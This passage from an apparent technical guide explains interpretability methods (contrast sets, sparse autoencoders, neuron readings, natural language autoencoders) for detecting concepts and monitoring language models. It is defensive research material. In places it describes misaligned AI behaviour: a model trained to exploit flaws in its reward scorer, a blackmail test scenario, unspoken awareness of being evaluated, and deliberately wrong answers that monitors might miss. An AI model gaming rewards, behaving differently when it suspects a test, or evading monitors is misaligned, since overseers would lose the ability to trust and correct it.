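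In this contrast set, the prompts with a prefix are longer and give the model a role to play, so part of the vector for "afraid of marriage" may represent role-play in general. Giving the other prompts a neutral role of about the same length would remove much of that difference.

### When the examples differ in more than the concept

A confound is anything other than the concept that differs systematically between the two groups of examples. Suppose the harmful requests in the earlier example were also longer than the harmless ones, and length affects the second entry of the activations. The harmful requests are now at (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the harmless ones are still at (1, 1) and (1, 3).

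The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 2), and the difference is (3, 3). Scaled to length 1, the direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), a mixture of harm and length in equal parts. The harmful requests read 4.95 and 7.78 and the harmless ones 1.41 and 2.83, so the halfway threshold is 4.24. The detector still sorts all four examples correctly. It fails on texts in which harm and length do not go together:

| New text | Activation | Direction (1, 0), threshold 2.5 | Direction (0.71, 0.71), threshold 4.24 |
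|---|---|---|---|
| Long and harmless | (1, 7) | 1, not flagged | 5.66, wrongly flagged |
| Short and harmful | (3, 1) | 3, flagged | 2.83, missed |

Logistic regression, a more sophisticated formula, doesn't solve the problem. With almost no penalty on the weights, it gives a direction of about (0.89, 0.45) and a threshold of 3.35 on the same four texts. This direction relies less on length but still flags the long harmless text, which scores 4.02. Steering with either vector would change length along with harm. In a real model no entry is labelled "length", so the mistake is hard to see from the vector itself.

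Developers have made this kind of mistake with real detectors. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested malicious-prompt detectors on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The detectors wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of these questions. The detectors in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Both sets of detectors had partly learned vocabulary that tends to accompany harm.

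Honesty is especially hard to isolate because a chatbot's true statements also tend to be its most likely answers and to comply with its instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate truth from these other properties. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Other tests made the false answer more likely than the true one, or gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Each of the eight existing detectors the researchers examined failed at least one test.

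### Building a contrast set that avoids confounds

The most direct remedy is to vary the concept and the suspected confound independently. In the example, this means using both short and long texts in each group:

| | Short | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | (3, 1), (5, 3) | (3, 4), (5, 6) | (4, 3.5) |
| **Harmless** | (1, 1), (1, 3) | (1, 4), (1, 6) | (1, 3.5) |

The difference is (3, 0), the direction is (1, 0) again, and the long harmless text at (1, 7) reads only 1.

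In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) applied this design to detectors meant to show whether a model is processing a test or a real user's request. Such detectors usually learn to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, but benchmark questions also have a rigid format, often with multiple-choice answers. A detector trained in the usual way classified 98.8 percent of benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat requests. When Devbunova had the chat requests rewritten in benchmark format, the detector classified 94.5 percent of them as tests too. Training on tests and real requests in both formats cut this error to 7.2 percent. However, all the informal test examples came from one collection of dialogues, so the new detector may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

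When one side cannot be rewritten, an alternative is to match the two groups. Devbunova's groups also differed in length, with a median of 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 ranges of length and drew the same number of chat requests from each range. This keeps the texts natural but discards many of them.

*Rift* (2026) instead padded the shorter prompts when comparing how varied a small model's activations were under instructions to lie and instructions to be honest. It added repeated filler to the honest prompts until they had as many tokens as the lying prompts. This reduced the ratio of lying to honest variation from 1.49 to 1.33, but activations still varied more under the lying prompt for all 20 facts in the test. Length therefore explained only part of the gap. The lying prompts also contained role-play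 instructions, which could explain the rest.

To control for vocabulary, the contrast set needs to include harmless texts with alarming words and harmful requests in polite words. Describing a concept without naming it also helps. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) mixed sentences that name Paris with descriptions such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", in both Chinese and English, so the resulting vector should depend less on one word or language. The paper then used matched concepts, such as Tokyo for Paris, to help check whether a vector was specific to its concept.

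Developers can automate some of this work. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, had a language model write lists of clues for two related words, such as "bank" and "treasury". Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", and they differ only in clues such as "teller" or "bonds". The system then

- removes pairs that give away the answer, use vague words or differ in length by more than two tokens;
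- asks a language model to check the remaining pairs for balance and relevance;
- tests whether a simple classifier can tell the two lists apart from the model's activations;
- merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of every 500 pairs survived. The third check shows that a classifier can tell the lists apart by their activations, but the classifier may be relying on a confound rather than the intended concept.

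*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends that labelled examples for honesty include contexts where the model deceives as well as ones where it answers truthfully. If every example comes from a truthful model, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model gives" are always the same, and no formula can determine which the vector represents. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own detector on elementary facts and added answers that conflicted with instructions, so that truth no longer coincided with compliance. The detector passed all three of their confound tests.

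All these designs require someone to suspect the confound in advance. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studied concept vectors in image classifiers, suggests hard negative mining for confounds that nobody suspected. The developer collects the cases that a detector wrongly flags, adds them to the contrast set as counterexamples, and recomputes the vector. Checking the new vector then requires fresh examples, because the old mistakes are now part of its training data.

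## Finding concepts without labelled examples

A contrast set can find only concepts that someone has already thought of. This limits long-term control, because a new model may behave in ways nobody has written examples for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. The developers could not write a contrast set for the cause because they did not know what it was.

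Unsupervised methods look for structure in a model's activations on large amounts of text, and a person or another model then works out what that structure represents.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Concepts are hard to find by looking at single neurons because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron was active for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the concepts' vectors overlap.

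Suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts, "French" at (1, 0), "legal" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "medical" at (−0.5, −0.87). A text that is only French, at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). Its readings are 2 for French and −1 for the other two, so a detector that ignores negative readings finds only French. A text that is both French and legal, both at strength 2, has the activation (1, 1.74), and the readings for those two concepts are about 1 instead of 2. If all three concepts are present at strength 2, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works only when few of the concepts are present at once.

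A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. From an activation x it computes a strength z for each item in a large dictionary, then adds up the items to rebuild x:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and b is a fixed offset. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on these networks, explains that researchers want only a few strengths above zero for any input because they expect such a description to be easier to interpret. One version of the training loss is

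loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. For the activation (2, 0.1) and the three directions above, with no offset, using only "French" at strength 2 leaves an error of 0.01. Adding a little "legal" removes the error but uses two features. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.06 with one feature and 0.10 with two, so training favours the one-feature description. Other versions penalise the sum of the strengths instead, or keep only the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

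A penalty on the number of active features controls how often features are active on average, but some may still be active very often. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found features that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and were often hard to interpret. Adding a penalty on frequent features removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly worse.

### How features get their names

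Training produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually give a language model passages in which the feature is active to different degrees, and some in which it is inactive, and ask for a description. They then give a model only the description and have it predict how active the feature will be in new passages. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

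These scores can be low. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three models at writing feature descriptions, and the best model's descriptions averaged 0.33, where 1 would mean perfect correlation. A feature's description is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature represents, and someone has to test it before relying on it.

The method became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held its activation far above its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which brought the bridge into conversations on almost any subject. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the research, notes that a developer has to train the dictionary only once per model, and that looking for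 further concepts then usually takes little time or compute.

The demonstration showed that a feature found without labels can strongly affect what a model writes. But a feature named for the texts that activate it may not have the expected effect when used for steering. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features for "green" that later parts of the model use differently.

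### A catalogue of safety features

Weng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to catalogue 1,758 safety-related features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find them, the researchers prepared 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other left it out but kept the rest of the wording as similar as possible. The researchers selected features that were active on enough of the sensitive queries and rarely active on their counterparts.

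So although the autoencoders learned without labels, finding the safety features among their 20,480 directions still required labelled pairs. The training data also consisted of conversations about the same four subjects, so the catalogue is unlikely to reveal a danger outside them. It does divide those subjects more finely than most people would think to in advance, with 309 features for pornography alone, including ones for website addresses and slang.

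Weng and colleagues also varied how many features the autoencoder could use at once. The results at one layer were:

| Features allowed at once | Reconstruction error | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The most accurate reconstruction contained no usable safety features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A developer therefore cannot use low reconstruction error as evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

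### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in prompts to the Gemma 2 9B model. They expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to pick up fewer confounds than an ordinary linear detector, and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used other jailbreaks and other innocuous instructions.

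They scored detectors by the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one. The ordinary linear detector scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not separate even the training prompts. A detector with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

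They also trained linear detectors on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that the detector needed for unfamiliar prompts.

This is strong evidence against replacing a good linear detector with sparse features on this task, but it covers only one concept in one model. Smith and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or represent confounds as clearly as the concept.

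The comparison also understates how useful the autoencoder was. Only the harmless training set contained questions, so a feature that responds to question marks was among those that best separated the two sets. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before training the linear detector, which might otherwise have learned them. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods without an autoencoder could find such flaws about as well. Adding sparse features to a set of other detectors did not consistently improve results either.

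The result leaves open whether sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues still considered them promising for investigating mysterious failures, but gave the research lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which members of the team published that December, describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems whose solutions they could measure. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months over its older aim of decomposing models completely.

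### Reading single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Neurons here are the units inside a layer's MLP, not the entries of the residual stream. Each neuron computes one number from the activation it receives, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. It therefore works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the text.

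In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that superposition explains confusing neurons. He helped find the circuit that introduced the idea in image models, and now thinks he misread it. He argues that a neuron usually starts with one function and adds related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". These seem unrelated unless one knows how the neuron developed.

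Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A neuron can have a positive or a negative value, and he counts each sign as a "pole". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested parts of the idea on a newer Qwen model. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron apart from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test, though, because random text seldom resembles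 the passages that activate the neuron.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an online reply, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. With the same limit on prediction error, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. A complete account of one prediction may therefore become longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

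Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two contexts that have little in common: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

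*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used neurons to detect concepts and steer models. For each concept, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose matching neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the words they promote. This requires no labelled examples and no extra network. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. The study also used neurons to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models and to examine attempts to make models forget hazardous facts.

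If this holds for other models, developers could search for many concepts without training a dictionary for each new model. Concepts would still interfere with each other, because a model's neurons write to a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 459,000 MLP neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions.

### The Jacobian lens

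Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find out which words a neuron promotes. The lens translates a vector at a middle layer into a list of words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the entries of a middle-layer activation, and the outputs come from later in the model. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table per layer. It then multiplies an activation by that table to estimate the activation's typical effect on later processing, and expresses that effect as words.

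Noise can distort the plain average. If one entry of the table is 2 at three positions and −10 at a fourth, the average is −1, and the lens would treat a positive effect as a negative one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revision called the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and fits a separate table to each. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out words that appear for no good reason and calculates the Jacobians differently.

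In preliminary tests, J++ more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as a fact it needs for the answer but never writes down. The final lens is still one table per layer, so running it takes little compute. However, it shows only an average effect, and its output is a list of single words, which is a poor way to express a complicated thought such as "the user wants me to agree, but the figures are wrong".

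### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training minimises the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.5, 0.8) from one description, an error of 0.01, and (0, 1) from another, an error of 0.40. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

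The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs without preparatory training, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This may have introduced biases of its own. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the explained variation only slightly, so the two models were probably not relying on a hidden code.

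For the unexpected Russian answers, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The researchers didn't have to guess this concept before looking. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, sometimes with odd results. This is evidence that the model used at least part of what the description referred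 to.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this tool to look for evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents its situation as a test. Such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so a developer could wrongly conclude that steering or training had worked.

In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run of this test, the model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

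To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 percent), and both were about designing tests. Of the 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5 percent. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote about being tested.

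No one can directly observe whether the model represented the situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. The rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

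These checks make it likely that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness. They do not show how strongly the model represents it, because the rate depends on how many tokens are sampled. In the blackmail test, the tool found less awareness than appeared openly in the model's responses, probably because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response. Some flagged descriptions also only name a benchmark, such as "GPQA-style question". Recognising an exam format, which misled Devbunova's detectors, is different from suspecting that a dangerous opportunity is fake.

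### How an explanation can be wrong

Descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, the tool named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several tokens. They found both patterns in claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about what the model is planning or trying to hide.

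A true claim can also be misleading. In another test, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions at that token referred to deception. Descriptions at earlier tokens did not, so the researchers concluded that the model had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this conclusion. The model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and that result outweighed the tool's output.

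The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. A linear detector is much less able to do this. The tool may also miss information that the model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The main training run for a model with 27 billion parameters took 16 high-end processors a day and a half. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens. This rules out using the method to check all of a model's traffic.

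### Choosing a method

Whether someone can already name the concept matters more than which method is newest.

| Situation | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A known concept with good examples | A contrast set and a linear detector | Confounds and unfamiliar texts |
| A known concept with few or no examples | Neurons or sparse features with matching descriptions | Whether the description predicts activity in new texts |
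| A dataset that may contain confounds | Sparse features that differ most between the two groups | Whether the difference belongs to the concept |
| Unexplained behaviour in a few conversations | A natural language autoencoder, or the cheaper J++ lens | Repeated themes, training data and a second method |

In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a natural language autoencoder was more useful than sparse autoencoders for helping AI agents explain a model's unusual behaviour. Anthropic had deliberately trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify this as the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because their features captured individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the reason for them. A natural language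 autoencoder trained at a later layer of the same model revealed some of the habits but missed the cause, so failing to find a concept at one layer is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Once an unsupervised method finds a candidate concept, a developer can write a contrast set for it and train a linear detector. The detector needs so little compute that it can run on every conversation, and the developer can use labelled examples to measure how often it is wrong.

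## Testing a concept detector and using it to monitor a model

If a detector is accurate, the activations contain information that separates one set of examples from another, but the model may not use this information. For instance, a detector could tell prompts in capital letters from other prompts even if the model answered both in the same way. An accurate detector may also measure a confound rather than the intended concept.

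A developer who only wants to flag conversations can use a detector even if it reads information that the model itself doesn't use. But the detector has to keep working on real traffic, where almost every message is harmless.

### Five checks

The most basic check is to test the detector on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and a linear detector with that many weights can usually separate 500 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples therefore means very little. Closely related examples, such as a true and a false answer to the same question, should all go in the same set, either training or held-out.

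Held-out examples from the same collection as the training data share its quirks, so the next check uses data from a different source. Kramár and colleagues trained detectors for Google's Gemini on ordinary requests from one Google product and tested them on requests from another.

Look-alike cases resemble examples of the concept but aren't examples themselves. For the Gemini tests, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled harmless questions that resemble requests for help with an attack, such as one asking how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. A detector that has learned only the vocabulary of hacking will flag these questions.

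A developer can use control labels to test whether a detector could have succeeded by memorising something irrelevant. Suppose the examples cover 20 topics. The developer tosses a coin for each topic, gives every example on that topic the resulting label, and trains a new detector. If the new detector predicts these meaningless labels well on held-out examples, it can recognise topics, and the original detector may have relied on them too. The original detector's accuracy on the real labels should be much higher than the new detector's accuracy on the control labels.

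A causal test checks whether the model uses the information that the detector finds. The developer changes the activations along the detector's direction and observes whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Linear detectors identified hallucinations better than chance in the larger models, but steering along the detectors' directions did not correct the hallucinations in any of the seven.

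### Why a causal test can fail

A failed causal test does not prove that the model ignores the concept, because the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a model represents three sentences in English and Chinese as follows:

| Sentence | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| **B** | (2, 2) | (5, 3) |
| **C** | (4, 4) | (7, 5) |

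The direction (1, −1) separates the languages perfectly, because its dot product is 0 with every English activation and 2 with every Chinese one. But adding (1, −1) to the English version of sentence B gives (3, 1), which is the Chinese version of sentence A. The addition changes the detector's output to "Chinese", but it also changes the sentence's meaning.

Adding (3, 1) translates all three sentences correctly, but this direction is a poor detector. The English readings along it are 0, 8 and 16, and the Chinese readings are 10, 18 and 26. These ranges overlap, so no threshold separates the two languages. A developer may need one vector for detection and another for steering.

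In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), an early version of the *Science* study on Recursive Feature Machines, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues make the same point with a diagram. In practice, the directions they found by training detectors often worked for steering too. They consider why this happens a fundamental open question.

### Results on public benchmarks

Beaglehole and colleagues tested their detectors on seven benchmarks for hallucinated, harmful, toxic or untruthful text. For comparison, they used some simpler detectors and asked two language models to judge the same text. One was the model whose activations the detector read, and the other was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The accuracies for hallucinations, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, were:

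| Benchmark | Task | Best detector | Llama as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HaluEval** | Tell hallucinated answers from correct ones | 93.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| **HaluEval, general** | Apply directions learned on HaluEval to other chatbot responses | 84.6% | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| **FAVA** | Decide whether a text contains any hallucination | 68.4% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| **HaluEval-Wild** | Sort questions likely to cause hallucinations into six types | 70.2% | 39.9% | 46.2% |

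GPT-4o has the same score and error margin on the first two tasks, which may be a copying mistake.

The other three benchmarks used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most of the relevant cases and most of its flags are correct. With Llama-3.3-70B, the best detectors scored 0.850 on harmful requests to AI agents, while GPT-4o scored 0.127. On toxic chat messages, the best detectors scored 0.754 and GPT-4o scored 0.544, though a model built specifically for that benchmark reached 0.772. On true and false statements, the best detectors scored 0.909 and GPT-4o scored 0.899. GPT-4o may have had an advantage there, because its predecessors had written many of the statements.

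The detector beat GPT-4o by 28.6 percentage points on HaluEval but by only 1.5 on FAVA. Each FAVA test used 100 texts, and accuracy typically varied by about 4 points between random splits, so a 1.5-point lead could easily be chance. Llama, used as a judge, scored 54 percent on FAVA without correctly identifying a single hallucination, so a detector could have scored at least that much by calling every text clean.

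The HaluEval result probably depends heavily on the length of the answers. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the benchmark's false answers when asked to hallucinate, and they were much longer than the correct ones. About 90 percent of correct answers had fewer than 25 characters, but only 5 percent of hallucinated answers did. A rule that labeled every answer of 25 characters or more a hallucination would therefore correctly classify about 90 percent of the correct answers and 95 percent of the false ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 92.5 percent, nearly the same as the detector's.

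Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a simple classifier to confirm the problem. The classifier was not given the questions, only six surface features of the answers, including the number of words, negations and hedges such as "probably". Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.973, meaning that it scored a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

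The detector could learn such a shortcut from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4o had none. The comparison therefore doesn't show that activations reveal hallucinations better than text does. It also doesn't prove that the detector relied on length, because that would require a test on answers of equal length. Natural errors can have the same bias. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do.

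Newer detectors score even higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, where surface features are almost enough on their own. Its scores of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, are more informative. The six surface features reached only 0.715 there, so they cannot account for the whole result. However, Namjoo and colleagues cite a text classifier that chose the correct TruthfulQA answer 83 percent of the time without seeing the question, so the answers must contain other clues. They removed the most revealing of the 790 answer pairs, leaving 476 on which the six features did barely better than chance. Testing a detector on this smaller set would show how much of its accuracy depends on those features.

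Questions can also contain shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that several benchmarks include questions with only two possible answers. A detector may learn to predict that the model will answer correctly whenever a question has this format.

### What activations add to the text

If a method that needs less compute predicts a model's behaviour equally well, a developer has little reason to read the model's activations. In the models above 410 million parameters that Roy and colleagues tested, the model's confidence in its output predicted hallucination better than any activation detector, by up to 0.157 in AUROC. The detectors' advantage was that they could flag a likely hallucination before the model wrote anything.

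Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained detectors to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Detectors that read a different model's activations usually did about as well as detectors that read the model's own. The three models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. The detectors were therefore probably measuring largely how hard each question was. A detector that measures difficulty would miss a model that deliberately answered an easy question wrongly.

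On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent for facts but none for mathematics. The advantage for facts grew in later layers, which is consistent with the model retrieving something from its own memory.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) compared monitors that read the activations a model used to produce its answer with monitors that read the same model's activations on an altered copy of the conversation. In a task on sycophancy, four models judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

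| What the monitor used | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original activations | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Activations from the same text in a different chat format | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Using the original activations instead of the best altered copy improved AUROC by at most 0.014. A separate test showed that the monitors could read information that was not in the text. The researchers added a vector with a random sign to the activations, and the monitors learned to identify the sign. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint would sway the model.

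These results cover only one-word answers from models that were not allowed to write out their reasoning. On this task, the same model could still get most of the useful information by rereading the conversation. Deception over a long project may leave different traces, so a monitor for it needs to be compared separately with one that reads only the text.

### Rare harms and false alarms

AUROC does not depend on how common harmful messages are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 10 of a million messages are harmful, and a detector catches 95 percent of harmful messages with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. On average, it will flag 9.5 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct, even though it classifies 99.9 percent of all messages correctly.

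A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also catches 95 percent of harmful messages, has a false positive rate of 1 percent, and makes its errors independently of the first detector. The table shows how many messages remain after each stage:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All messages** | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| **Flagged by the detector** | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
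| **Flagged by both, with independent errors** | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| **Flagged by both, if the second check repeats half the false alarms** | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |

The 47 percent depends on the second check wrongly flagging only 1 percent of the detector's false alarms. Such a low rate is doubtful if both checks read the same activations. If the model represents "How to kill a Python process" much like a violent request, two detectors trained on its activations may both flag the question. Training them on the same examples makes shared mistakes even more likely.

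A text classifier can be a better second check. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared how an activation detector and two text classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. The rankings from the detector and a text classifier were less alike than those from the two text classifiers, and combining the detector with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The comparison used attacks rather than harmless messages, so a developer still has to measure on ordinary traffic whether the systems raise the same false alarms.

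### Google's detectors for Gemini

While developing cyberattack detectors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs often failed on very long inputs, such as prompts that hid a harmful request among several software projects. Some test prompts contained about a million tokens.

A simple linear detector averages its scores for every token. Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful request scores 5, and the other 899,980 tokens in the prompt score −1. The average is −0.9999, so the request has almost no effect. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, but then a single high-scoring token in a long harmless text can cause a false alarm. The design the researchers selected for further tests takes the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 5 and the nine around it score −1, the average is −0.4, while a 10-token stretch of the request still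 averages 5. The real detector also learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

The researchers compared their detectors with language models that they prompted to classify the same requests. None of the test data came from the same source as the training data:

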